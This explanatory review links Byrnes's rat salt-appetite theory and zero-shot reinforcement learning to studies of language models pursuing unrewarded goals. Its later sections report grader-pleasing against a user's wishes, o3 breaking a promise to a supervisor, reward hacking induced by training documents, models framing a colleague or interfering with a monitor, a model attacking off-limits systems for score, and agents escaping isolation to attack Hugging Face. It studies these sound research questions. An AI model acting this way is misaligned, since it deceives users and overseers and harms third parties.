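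In the other route, the bodily predictions stay the same when the body changes, but the evaluator responds to them differently. In Byrnes's explanation of the salt lever, a rat expects salt just as strongly before salt depletion as after it, and only the evaluator's response changes, from bad to good.

Neither route worked for the rats that had never drunk sugar water while thirsty. Their valence predictor had no experience of that combination. Their brains had an inborn rule that drinking is good during thirst, and they had learned that the lever led to a drink, but what they had learned about the lever did not reach the part of the brain that contained the rule.

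### Why bodily predictions fade

Byrnes thinks the information failed to arrive because bodily predictions weaken much faster than predictions of valence when time, distraction or extra steps come before the outcome. In his example, a person's heart races and they blush when their crush is about to walk into the room and ask them out. If the crush has instead said that the person must get a job first, the person may spend an evening checking the spelling in a cover letter. The hope of romance still motivates them, but it no longer makes their heart race.

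He gives no rates, but made-up ones illustrate the idea. Suppose that with each step back from the taste, a bodily prediction falls to 30% of its size and a learned value falls to 90%.

| What the rat is thinking of | Steps before the taste | Bodily prediction | Learned value, after experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The salt lever, just before the squirt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opening the flap in front of a drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
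| Pressing a lever, walking to the flap and opening it | 3 | 0.03 | 0.73 |

For a thirsty rat that has never drunk sugar water in that state, the bodily prediction adds only 0.03 to the idea of pressing the lever, too little to make a visible difference. Once the rat has drunk sugar water while thirsty, the learned value of the sugar water can add 0.73. The bodily prediction is also about eleven times as strong at the flap as at the lever, which would explain why hunger affected flap opening directly but affected lever pressing only after further experience.

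The same reasoning explains why the test chamber, rather than what the lever had produced, seemed to drive depleted rats' pressing. The rats were in the chamber when they tasted salt, but they had pressed the lever earlier, before walking to the drink.

The salt lever was out for eight seconds before the squirt, which ought to be long enough for a prediction to fade. Byrnes replies that the lever and its sound were the same throughout, so the rat generalised from the last second to the first. An experimenter could test this with a sound that changed steadily during the eight seconds, or with a silent gap before the salt. On his account, newly depleted rats should then be slower to show interest.

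A reader of the 2024 post observed that "fading" could mean more than one thing. Bodily predictions might spread back slowly but eventually reach the earlier steps, or they might stay weak there however long training lasts. Testing rats after different amounts of training could distinguish these possibilities, although very long training also strengthens habits.

In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, at least for humans. His evidence had included Dickinson's trip to find watermelon, during which Dickinson became nauseous only when he was close to the fruit. But after he had gagged on it, the mere idea of watermelon would presumably have made him nauseous, so some bodily predictions must reach quite far. Byrnes suggested that the brain may have several predictors for nausea, some more sensitive to weak triggers than others, and that eating the watermelon let one set train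 another. He also suggested that some of the predictors' input signals, such as certain smell signals, come only from real experience, while others can also come from imagination. The predictors might have learned to use the experience-only signals after Dickinson was sick, and the others only after he ate the watermelon. Byrnes still thinks that predictions of valence reach further.

### What the theory predicts that its rivals do not

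A planner that makes reward queries should value a drink correctly from any number of steps away, as long as it can foresee the drink. With reward bases, a prediction of salt fades with distance only as fast as any other learned value. In Byrnes's theory, by contrast, the immediate effect of a bodily need should shrink within a few steps, even when the animal can plan much further ahead. Under this theory, if a lamp came on before the salt lever appeared, a newly salt-depleted rat should rush to the lever but show little interest in the lamp.

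Animals' weaker revaluation of indirect cues supports this, as does the difference between the flap and the lever. But Byrnes proposed the steep fading after reading about such results, so they don't independently confirm it. The lamp experiment would be a fairer test if researchers measured how well the rats had learned the sequence.

The theory is also hard to refute, because it can explain a surprising success as generalisation through the valence predictor and can attribute a surprising failure to a weak bodily prediction. Byrnes concedes that even the salt-lever result could have come from generalisation. He also says that when he reads about the effects of disabling a brain region, he can usually think of several explanations within his framework.

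The predictor also needs real events to learn from. A rat that had never tasted anything salty would have no trained predictor, so the theory is better at explaining why animals pursue outcomes they have experienced but never found rewarding than why they pursue outcomes they have never experienced. For sexual attraction, Byrnes suggests that inborn responses to certain sights, sounds, smells and touches provide the training signal instead.

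### Objections from readers

One commenter, Shmi, thought the theory was more complicated than necessary. In Shmi's view, the rat remembers that the lever tastes salty, low sodium creates an urge for salt, and the two together produce the behavior. Byrnes largely agreed, but said that this left out the step he was trying to explain. Levers did not exist when the rat's inborn circuits evolved, so its memory of one is an unlabelled item in a learned model, and something has to connect the urge for salt to that item. His reply is fair, but it shows only that some connection must exist, not that it is a predictor of this kind.

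Byrnes thinks that the planner first produces an option, such as the carrot in the fridge, and the inborn circuits then respond to it. JenniferRM proposed the reverse order, in which inborn circuits rank every known food by what the body lacks and the planner then looks for a way to get the best one. Byrnes argued that a hungry person tends to settle for the first easy food that comes to mind instead of working down a list of better foods they don't have.

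Ben Smith pointed out that if a shortage simply made salt taste good, depleted rats should like the saltiest solution best, but they prefer a moderately salty one. Smith argued that several salt-related signals must contribute. Byrnes's evaluator could accommodate this only if it received both a prediction of useful sodium and a prediction of a harsh taste. *Neural Circuits Underlying Salt-Taste Valence* supports such a division, reporting that separate circuits in the mammalian brain control attraction and aversion to salt.

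### Evidence from the brain

Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution had given the brain many specialised training signals, defends the theory in the magazine Asterisk. He cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The theory places the inborn rules in these regions, and a large collection of rules would need many types of cell. He also cites young songbirds, whose dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song they have memorised from an older bird. These error signals disappear when the bird sings to a mate.

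The songbird evidence is more useful than the cell types, which fit any theory with many inborn drives. The songbirds show that a reward signal can depend on what the animal has learned as well as on its situation. Neither result shows that an inborn salt circuit receives a learned prediction of salt, and Marblestone himself calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

Research on sodium appetite comes closer to showing such an evaluator. *Chemosensory modulation of neural circuits for sodium appetite* describes brainstem neurons that drive the appetite for sodium and quickly change their activity when the animal detects it. Sodium delivered straight to the stomach does not have this rapid effect. The neurons therefore combine the body's need with a sensory signal, as the evaluator would, but in these experiments the signal came from real sodium rather than from a learned prediction.

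Researchers could test this directly by recording from these neurons when a rat sees the salt lever on its first day of depletion, before it has tasted salt in that state. If the neurons respond to the lever as they do to the taste, a learned prediction must be reaching an inborn circuit. The researchers could then silence the suspected predictor. Byrnes's theory implies that the rats would then lose interest in the lever but still enjoy salt placed on their tongues, because the taste has its own path to the inborn circuits.

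Byrnes also said in 2020 that he strongly expected rats without a neocortex to fail the lever test. He said Wirsig and Grill's study of such rats does not settle the question, because it did not test whether they would seek salt based only on an unpleasant memory. He was even more confident that rats would fail if they had also lost the hippocampus, which he counted as part of the learning system. So if rats that had lost only the neocortex passed the test, that would count against his theory without refuting it.

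### What an engineer would have to build

Byrnes studies the rats partly because he thinks engineers might copy the mechanism. They would need four components:

- a learned model of the world whose internal activity other software can monitor
- a sensor that detects the event in question
- a predictor trained to forecast the sensor's reading from the model's internal activity
- a fixed rule that converts the forecast and the machine's present condition into reward, based on changes in the forecast.

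A robot might be sprayed with coolant whenever a yellow light comes on. The spray is a nuisance at normal temperatures, so the robot learns to avoid the light, while its predictor learns that the light means coolant. If the fixed rule makes coolant good above 80°C, the robot should approach the light the first time it overheats. The engineer doesn't have to include the light in the rule or find out how the predictor represents it.

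Byrnes described the rats as a case of the genome successfully installing a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that evolution had selected only for passing on genes, yet rats ended up with a mix of other drives and no concept of that aim. Byrnes answered that his engineers would write the inborn part themselves rather than leave it to a process like evolution. This answers the objection to his comparison, but the engineers would have to write the rule correctly, because any mistake in it would become part of the machine's goals.

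The predictor also needs a measurable event to learn from. A sensor can easily detect coolant on a robot's casing, but no sensor can detect whether an action has made people's lives better. The cheating problem would also return if the planner could find thoughts that raise the forecast without bringing any coolant. An engineer would then have to keep correcting the predictor faster than the planner learned to fool it.

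## Artificial agents given a new goal after training

The designers of an artificial agent can log every reward it receives, so they can be certain that a goal was never rewarded. Researchers have built several kinds of agent that can go straight to something that has never brought them a reward, if someone first tells them to.

### A bell that never paid

In a hypothetical example, an agent is trained in a corridor of six squares, numbered from left to right, with a bell in square 2 and a coin in square 6. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the coin, which ends the trial, and nothing for reaching the bell. It starts each trial in a random square and sometimes moves at random, so by the end of training it has passed the bell hundreds of times in both directions.

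The engineer then changes the rewards so that the bell gives 1 and the coin gives 0, and puts the agent in square 4. Both objects are two steps away, in opposite directions. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.9. An agent that takes one step in the wrong direction and turns back needs four steps, which reduces the value to 0.9³, or about 0.73.

A plain value learner has stored 0.9 for moving right and 0.73 for moving left, so it moves right, to the coin. A planner with a learned reward model can plan a route to the bell, but it also goes to the coin because its reward model still predicts a reward of 0 for the bell and 1 for the coin. Tolman and Honzik's rats were in a similar position before their first meal in the maze, when they had learned the route to the food box but had no reason to take it.

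### Making the goal an input

A goal-conditioned agent learns Q(s, a, g), the value of action a in state s when the goal is g. The goal is one of the network's inputs, so the engineer can change it from square 6 to square 2 without retraining. But if the agent has only trained with square 6 as its goal, its output for square 2 could be anything.

Training an agent on many goals helps it reach a new one, because the routes to different goals often overlap. However, *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents have needed experience with millions of tasks to generalise well in complex environments.

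Hindsight relabelling, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets an agent learn about more goals from the same experience. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) explains that the algorithm takes a trial in which the agent missed its goal, picks a state the agent did reach, and stores a copy of the trial with that state as the goal.

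Suppose the corridor agent was looking for the coin but wandered from square 4 to square 3 and then to square 2. The original record contains no reward. The copy changes the goal to square 2, so the last step earns a reward of 1. After enough copies like this, the agent values moving left at 0.9 and moving right at 0.73 when its goal is square 2, so it goes to the bell on the first trial.

The environment had never rewarded the agent for reaching the bell, but the training program had written such rewards into the agent's memory. The bell is a never-rewarded goal only if these artificial rewards don't count.

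### Weighting known features

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced a method that extends Dayan's successor representation. The designer, or another learning program, chooses a list of features φ(s) that describe each state. A reward function is then a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the reward in a state is the weighted sum φ(s) · w. The agent learns ψ(s, a), the discounted total of each feature that it expects after taking action a in state s. The value of the action is

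Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

In the corridor, one feature could equal 1 at the coin and the other could equal 1 at the bell. The training weights are (1, 0), and the engineer gives the agent the new goal by changing them to (0, 1).

New weights alone do not work, because ψ depends on how the agent will behave later. An agent that always heads for the coin expects (0.9, 0) after moving right. After moving left it expects (0.73, 0), since it would turn back at square 3. Under the new weights, both moves have a value of 0.

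Newer versions therefore learn separate predictions for many weightings from the same record of moves. For the weights (0, 1), such an agent predicts (0, 0.9) after moving left and (0, 0.73) after moving right, so it goes to the bell. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the features as pseudo-rewards. In effect, the agent has learned how valuable the bell would be if reaching it were rewarded, even though it never received that reward.

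### Supplying labelled states

Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to produce an agent that can act optimally for any reward function it receives after training, with no more learning or planning, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) trained one prominent method, the forward-backward representation, on moves without any rewards.

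The agent learns two functions. The backward function B turns each state s′ into a list of numbers that represents the ways of reaching it. The forward function F produces a list of the same length for the future that follows action a in state s, if the agent then follows a policy labelled z. Training adjusts both functions so that

F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ expected discounted visits to s′

where the visits are relative to how common s′ is in the training data. The agent learns both functions by a form of temporal-difference learning.

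The engineer then gives the agent a set of states labelled with their rewards. The agent multiplies each state's B by its reward r and takes the average:

z = average of r(s) × B(s)

The value of an action is F(s, a, z) · z, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Touati and Ollivier prove that a perfectly trained agent of this kind acts optimally for any reward function.

In the corridor, B for each square could be a list of six numbers, with a 1 in that square's place and 0s elsewhere. The engineer labels square 2 with 1 and the other squares with 0. Apart from a scaling factor, z is then (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which picks out the expected visits to square 2. If only the first arrival counts, moving left is worth 0.9 and moving right is worth 0.73.

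An engineer can also use labelled states to specify goals that a goal-conditioned agent has no input for. To send an agent to state g while keeping it away from state h, the engineer can set z to B(g) − λB(h), where λ sets the penalty for h. To send it to the nearer of two states, the engineer adds their B values. Touati and Ollivier showed example paths of their agents succeeding at both kinds of task in several environments, but did not measure success rates.

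### Where the bell's worth comes from

The table compares the agents' first move from square 4 after the change.

| Agent | How the engineer gives it the new goal | Value of left | Value of right | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value learner | No way to do so | 0.73 | 0.9 | To the coin |
| Planner with learned reward model | No way to do so | 0.73 | 0.9 | To the coin |
| Goal-conditioned, trained only on the coin | Enters square 2 as the goal | Untrained | Untrained | Unpredictable |
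| Goal-conditioned, with hindsight relabelling | Enters square 2 as the goal | 0.9 | 0.73 | To the bell |
| Successor features for many weightings | Changes the weights to (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.73 | To the bell |
| Forward-backward | Labels square 2 with 1 and the rest with 0 | 0.9 | 0.73 | To the bell |

The argument that past reward is not enough covers only learners that receive no instructions about the reward function. The agents that go to the bell are not counterexamples, because the engineer supplied the bell's new worth.

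The engineer can change where a forward-backward agent's labels come from without changing anything else. Touati and Ollivier describe several sources. If the engineer has the reward function as a formula, a program can apply it to states stored from training. This is a reward query about remembered outcomes. The labels can also come from a learned reward model. A model fitted to the corridor agent's old rewards would label the coin 1 and the bell 0, so the agent would go to the coin, as the planner did.

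A third possibility is to let the agent explore again and observe the new rewards. It then learns that the bell is good by reaching it and receiving a reward, much as a rat learns by tasting a food again.

The planner could also succeed if the engineer replaced its reward model with the new reward function. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) counts learned world models with planning as one of the main approaches to zero-shot learning. The planner in the table had already learned the way to the bell. It failed because, unlike the successful agents, it received no instruction.

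An engineer told each of these agents that the bell had become good. In an animal, the state of the body would have to provide that information, as it does in the reward-bases model, where the need for salt sets the weight on predicted salt.

### How well agents reach goals supplied later

Touati and Ollivier compared their forward-backward agents with goal-conditioned agents in two mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. The goals in the game were 148 screen positions, which the agent could reach only by avoiding monsters. The best forward-backward agents matched the goal-conditioned ones. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the goal-conditioned agent failed completely until the researchers added hindsight relabelling, and even then the forward-backward agent learned faster.

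*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) tested such methods more systematically. With good training data, forward-backward agents reached 85% of the performance of agents trained with rewards. The performance of successor-feature agents varied much more, depending on which features they used.

More recent results are less consistent. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) reimplemented seven zero-shot methods and tested them on ten groups of simulated robot tasks. The agents trained on recorded moves without rewards, so every test goal was new to them. The table gives some of their scores, averaged over eight training runs, or four for tasks in which the agent sees only images. The first two rows use a different scale from the others.

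| Tasks | Forward-backward | One-step forward-backward | Best of the other five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Ant-like robot in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Robot arm with one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Robot arm with one cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Zheng and colleagues developed the one-step method, which came first or close to first in five of the ten groups and on average scored about 1.4 times as much as the original. But no method was best in every group, and the two forward-backward methods almost always failed with the cube when they did not work from images.

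Zheng and colleagues suspect that their method does poorly on goal-reaching tasks because the agent earns a reward only at the goal, so z depends on a single value of B. The methods that do better on these tasks learn how far apart states are. Reaching the bell in the corridor is one of these tasks, so the worked example makes the forward-backward method look more reliable than it is.

The original method also has trouble settling on the right predictions because its predictions and its policy depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues tested it in a world with only three states, where the agent can stay at the start or move to either of two states that it can never leave. After 100,000 training updates, its predictions were still noticeably wrong. The one-step method instead predicts what would follow from the fixed behavior that produced the training data. Its errors were close to zero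 within 40,000 updates.

The one-step agent avoids this circularity by improving on the recorded behavior only once, so it may miss a goal that requires several rounds of improvement. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence does not apply to the original method, but they do not prove that the method cannot converge.

### Rewards that the features cannot express

Suppose the designer of the corridor agent had used one feature, "metal object", which is 1 at both the coin and the bell. The engineer now labels the bell with 1 and the coin with 0. If both objects are equally common in the data, the best weight is 0.5, so the agent values them equally and goes to whichever is nearer. If the engineer labels the coin with −1 instead, the best weight is 0 and the agent has no preference among the squares.

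No weighting of the agent's features can produce the new reward, so the reward is outside their span. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) proves that a simplified successor-feature method finds a nearly optimal policy, by its own measure, if the reward is within the span. When the reward is outside the span, the agent pursues the closest approximation its features allow, which may be a different goal.

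A salt learner with a single feature for unpleasant tastes would fail in the same way, because a positive weight on that feature would make bitterness attractive along with salt.

Forward-backward agents learn their own features, but they can't avoid the problem entirely. Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. The corridor has 12 such combinations, and six numbers were enough there only because the rewards depended on the square alone. A robot that moves continuously would need infinitely many. If an agent uses fewer numbers than an exact representation needs, its values can be wrong by any amount for some reward functions.

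Touati and Ollivier acknowledged in 2021 that any reward uncorrelated with B "is treated as 0". In their grid maze, an agent whose representation used 25 numbers often stopped right next to its goal, because the representation blurred neighboring squares. The blurring was much weaker with 75 numbers.

The proof shows that an agent will get some rewards wrong, but these may not be rewards anyone would want to use. The average-case guarantee is not very reassuring either. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that using the closest approximation is the best strategy on average if rewards are like white noise, with no pattern from one state to the next. Most useful goals do have a pattern, so a designer who knows something about future goals should be able to choose better features.

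The training data can also be too limited. If the corridor agent had never gone left of square 4, labelling square 2 would not give it a route there. Touati and Ollivier assume that the agent has already explored well, and the 2025 survey reports that earlier forward-backward methods did worse when the training data were small and lacked variety.

### Objects that agents passed but never sought

In the corridor, the agent had often reached the bell by accident. Carvalho and colleagues studied a harder case. Their agents learned routes to some objects in a grid maze, then were tested on reaching other objects that were near those routes but not on them. In one experiment, a shortcut to the test object also opened after training. The table shows how often each type of agent reached the test object in that experiment and in a similar test in a two-dimensional version of the game *Minecraft*.

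| Agent | Grid maze with shortcut | Two-dimensional *Minecraft* |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned | 0% | 0% |
| Goal-conditioned, with hindsight relabelling | 5.56% | 8.22% |
| Successor features | 7.65% | 0% |
| Multitask Preplay | 97.74% | 97.5% |

Hindsight relabelling helped little because it can only use states the agent reached as goals. The successor-feature agent could detect nearby objects, but it had not learned the moves that led off its usual route.

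Multitask Preplay, the researchers' own method, fills this gap by simulation. While the agent replays a past trip, the program picks another object the agent could have pursued, simulates the trip there, and trains the agent on the result. For example, an agent replaying a trip to the coin would practise turning aside to reach the bell.

The simulated trip ends with a reward, which the program calculates from the other goal's reward function. Multitask Preplay therefore queries that function during training and stores the answers for later. Carvalho and colleagues also gave it a perfect model of the world and a list of the possible goals, so its high scores do not show how well it would do if it had to learn these.

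*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can use what they happened to see while looking for something else. Each maze contained 20 objects. The agent trained to find 15 and passed the other five many times without ever having to look for them. The five were different in each maze, so an agent could learn what "go to the red sphere" meant in one maze and then be tested on it in another, where the red sphere had never been a goal.

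The researchers tested two kinds of agent:

- One learned by reinforcement from images, in 3,072 mazes of 49 rooms each. It had to find five objects in a row on each visit.
- The other learned to imitate the best routes, in 100 mazes of 25 rooms each.

Both kinds of agent could see no farther than two squares away. Both did much worse with the five untrained objects than with the trained ones, and some of their successes may have come from wandering until they found the object.

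These agents had the opposite problem to the salt-cue rats. The instruction specified what to look for, and they had learned to follow such instructions, but they could not use what they had seen to find the way. The rats could easily approach the cue but needed to know that salt had become good. To pursue a new goal, an agent therefore needs both something that makes the goal valuable to it and knowledge of the route in a form it can use.

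Lampinen and colleagues argue that training stores knowledge in a form suited to the task at hand. They showed this by training a language model on 4,096 invented codebooks. The model could recite a codebook, and could encode with any of its symbols when the codebook was in its context. Without the codebook, it almost always failed with symbols that it had seen defined but had never used for encoding.

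The researchers tested a remedy that resembles remembering a particular event. Before the agent acted, they gave it records of earlier experiences, including at least one that was relevant. This largely solved the codebook problem. Both kinds of maze agent also became clearly better at searching for untrained objects, though they remained far from perfect.

The researchers selected the records themselves, so the result looks better than what an agent could achieve alone. For the imitating agents, they had to choose routes that began at or near the agent's current position. The agents also had to learn how to use such records. When the reinforcement learners trained with only one goal per visit, or in only 100 mazes, they did poorly on the untrained objects even when given the right records.

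## Language models that pursue ends their training never rewarded

In the last section, some agents could go to the bell because an engineer supplied its new worth. A language model can learn such information from text before any training by reward. When engineers later train it by reward, they often use a program called a grader to score its answers. If the earlier text describes what graders score highly, the model can learn part of its reward function without having received those rewards.

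Such a model, like the agents that went to the bell, is not a counterexample to the argument that past reward is insufficient. Reading about a reward also differs from making a reward query, because a written description may be false.

Suppose a model adds chocolate to a recipe for onion soup, although nobody has ever rewarded it for doing so. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The prompt asked for chocolate, or mentioned that a grader likes it.
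- During training, the model read documents in which graders favor recipes with chocolate.
- Training rewarded the model for adding chocolate to cakes, and it generalised from cakes to soup.

The recipe would look the same in each case, so researchers have to change the prompt, the documents or the earlier rewards, while keeping everything else the same, to tell them apart.

### Goals stated in the prompt

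Engineers usually reward a language model for following many different instructions, so a new instruction can give it a new goal, as with the goal-conditioned agents. A prompt can also reveal what a grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt in which a user asked for an odd number, but a stray note mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request and gave an even number to satisfy the grader.

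The researchers picked this example by hand, so it does not show how often models behave this way. Prompts are also a poor way to measure that. In other examples, models suspected that the note about the grader was a test, and one sided with the user because it expected the real grader to reward that. A model that cares only about its score can therefore look loyal to the user. Researchers try to avoid this problem by putting the information about the grader in training documents instead of the prompt.

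### Preferences left out of reward training

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, separated what a language model had read about rewards from the rewards it had received. They first trained the model on invented documents about the preferences of reward models. Reward models here are programs that produce the rewards by scoring a language model's answers, unlike the learned reward models of earlier sections. They then trained the model to satisfy most of these preferences and left the others out of this training.

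Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta has released for anyone to use:

1. They trained Llama on documents describing 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in any recipe.
2. They collected six answers to each of many prompts, and scored each answer by how many of the relevant preferences it satisfied. They trained Llama to favor the two highest-scoring answers over the two lowest. At this stage they used 51 preferences, held out five of them, and tried to remove every example to which those five applied.
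3. They tested Llama on five of the rewarded preferences and all five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each.

Llama satisfied both kinds of preference more often after reward training than after reading the documents alone. The documents and the rewards probably both contributed. Rewarding a model for unnecessary decimal places, for example, gives it no reason to put chocolate in soup, so it would have to learn about the chocolate from the documents. But reading about the preferences had its full effect only after the researchers rewarded Llama for acting on others like them.

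How the researchers collected the answers may explain what Llama generalised. Four of the six answers to each prompt came from a version of Llama instructed to maximise its score, so the training favoured the kind of answer a score-seeking model would give. Llama may have learned to seek a high score even without the instructions.

Sheshadri and colleagues do not report results for a model given the same reward training but no documents, which would show how much generalisation could achieve alone. They also could not inspect the rewards Meta used to train Llama, so they can only be sure that their own training did not reward the held-out preferences.

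The type of training also mattered. When the researchers trained Llama only to imitate the high-scoring answers, it satisfied the held-out preferences less often than before. They suggest that their filter had missed some examples where a held-out preference applied but the answer did not satisfy it. Imitating these answers would teach Llama to ignore the preference, whereas comparing a good answer with a bad one would not, as long as neither satisfied it.

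Another test can distinguish an interest in reward from a general readiness to adopt any preference the model reads about. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which said that a reward model liked, for example, bullet points, and then asked about a different article. In other versions, the preference belonged to someone else, such as a mathematician. During training, a version of Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, became more responsive to reward models than to the others by 11 percentage points. For Llama, the increase was small and could have been due to chance.

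### The same rewards with opposite documents

Højmark and colleagues used a stricter control, giving two copies of the same model opposite documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The choice doesn't affect whether the code works. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, not how AI models behave, so the model cannot simply imitate a model it has read about.

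The researchers set the grader against another party because documents about a single party had given misleading results. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then given it documents in which European law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. With two opposed parties, the researchers can measure

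grader gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the other party prefers them

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other party.

These copies had the same history of rewards, like the two learners in the formal argument, so a consistent difference between them has to come from the documents rather than from past rewards for quotation marks.

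Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favor grew during the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap between them changed little, which makes it less likely that the later versions were simply better at remembering documents.

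The researchers then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either break the promise or leave its task unfinished. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

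| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The large difference arose because the late version mostly kept its promises after reading that the grader rewards honesty. It broke promises about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, so it did not learn to break them from the documents.

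The early version read the same documents and responded much less, so the documents alone do not explain the late version's behavior. The researchers think that reinforcement learning teaches a model to track its grader's preferences, because this earns a high score on almost any task. If so, the late version generalized from the many preferences it had been rewarded for satisfying to one it had only read about. The evidence for this change comes from a single training run, and the size of the effect varied between tests.

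### Documents about how a model behaves

A document can also change a model's behavior by describing the model itself. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about Claude, the company's model. One set describes Claude as often reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. The other describes it as never doing so. Neither set contains examples of reward hacking.

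The researchers trained models on one of the two sets of documents, then tested them on tasks that offered an incentive to cheat. They gave the models no rewards between this training and the test. The table shows how often two of the models cheated and how often they mentioned maximising reward in their written reasoning. XL was one of the researchers' most capable models.

| Model and measure | Before the documents | After "Claude often cheats" | After "Claude never cheats" |
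|---|---|---|---|
| XL, cheating | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, cheating | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Both sets of documents used words about rewards and cheating about equally often, so vocabulary does not explain the difference in cheating, but the claims about Claude probably do. A model trained on documents saying that Claude cheats may cheat because it is predicting what Claude would do, whether or not it is pursuing reward. Such prediction could also explain the increase in reasoning about reward, because the documents described Claude as driven to maximise reward. The experiment shows that training on text can produce cheating, but not that the model was using knowledge of what would be rewarded.

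Documents about Claude cheating did not increase cheating in one of the larger models, and the researchers could not explain why. Further, more realistic training removed most of the serious misbehavior and left only weaker effects.

Documents may still influence what a model learns from later rewards. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues first trained models to be helpful, after which the models rarely sought reward. The researchers then trained these models in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more, but those that had been trained on documents about Claude cheating also became much more likely to seek reward.

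### From one kind of cheating to wider misbehavior

In other studies, researchers rewarded a model for cheating, then looked for misbehavior they had not rewarded. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this result with four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

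The models learned about ways to cheat either from about 70,000 invented documents or from prompts that also asked them not to cheat. The researchers then trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where cheating earned full marks. As a control, they ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described how, but only two did when they had to rely on the documents. Misbehavior beyond cheating was inconsistent. Olmo 7B, one of the two that learned from the documents, misbehaved in 65% of trials in a test about framing a colleague, but in only 4% in a test about interfering with a monitor. Its control version had also begun to misbehave slightly, so it was less certain how much cheating contributed. The larger Olmo 32B misbehaved less overall, but clearly more than its control.

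Closing the loopholes is a good control because it separates the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. This control matters here because reading the documents had already increased misbehavior in two of the four models before they received any rewards, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase. For Olmo 32B, the comparison supports the view that misbehavior generalized from rewarded cheating, but the other models' results are too mixed to support a general rule.

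In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model at Anthropic in 80 of the company's own environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked off-limits computer systems to get a high score. The model they started from never did this.

Their model appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader and offered no high reward for misbehaving. This is more consistent with a model that had generalised towards getting high scores than with one that had become hostile or dishonest in general. Højmark and colleagues found a similar connection in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated as a result of training by Redwood Research. Its average grader gap for one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi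 K2.5, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

These two studies compare a model that learned to cheat with the same model before that training. This is a weaker control than training with the loopholes closed, since the change could have come from the extra reinforcement learning, whether or not it rewarded cheating. The o3 results make this a serious possibility, because that model became more responsive to its grader during a run meant to improve its abilities. To isolate the effect of cheating, Qi and colleagues would need to train another version of their model for just as long in environments it could not cheat.

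### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a computer-security test called ExploitGym, and an error had made some agents' tasks impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

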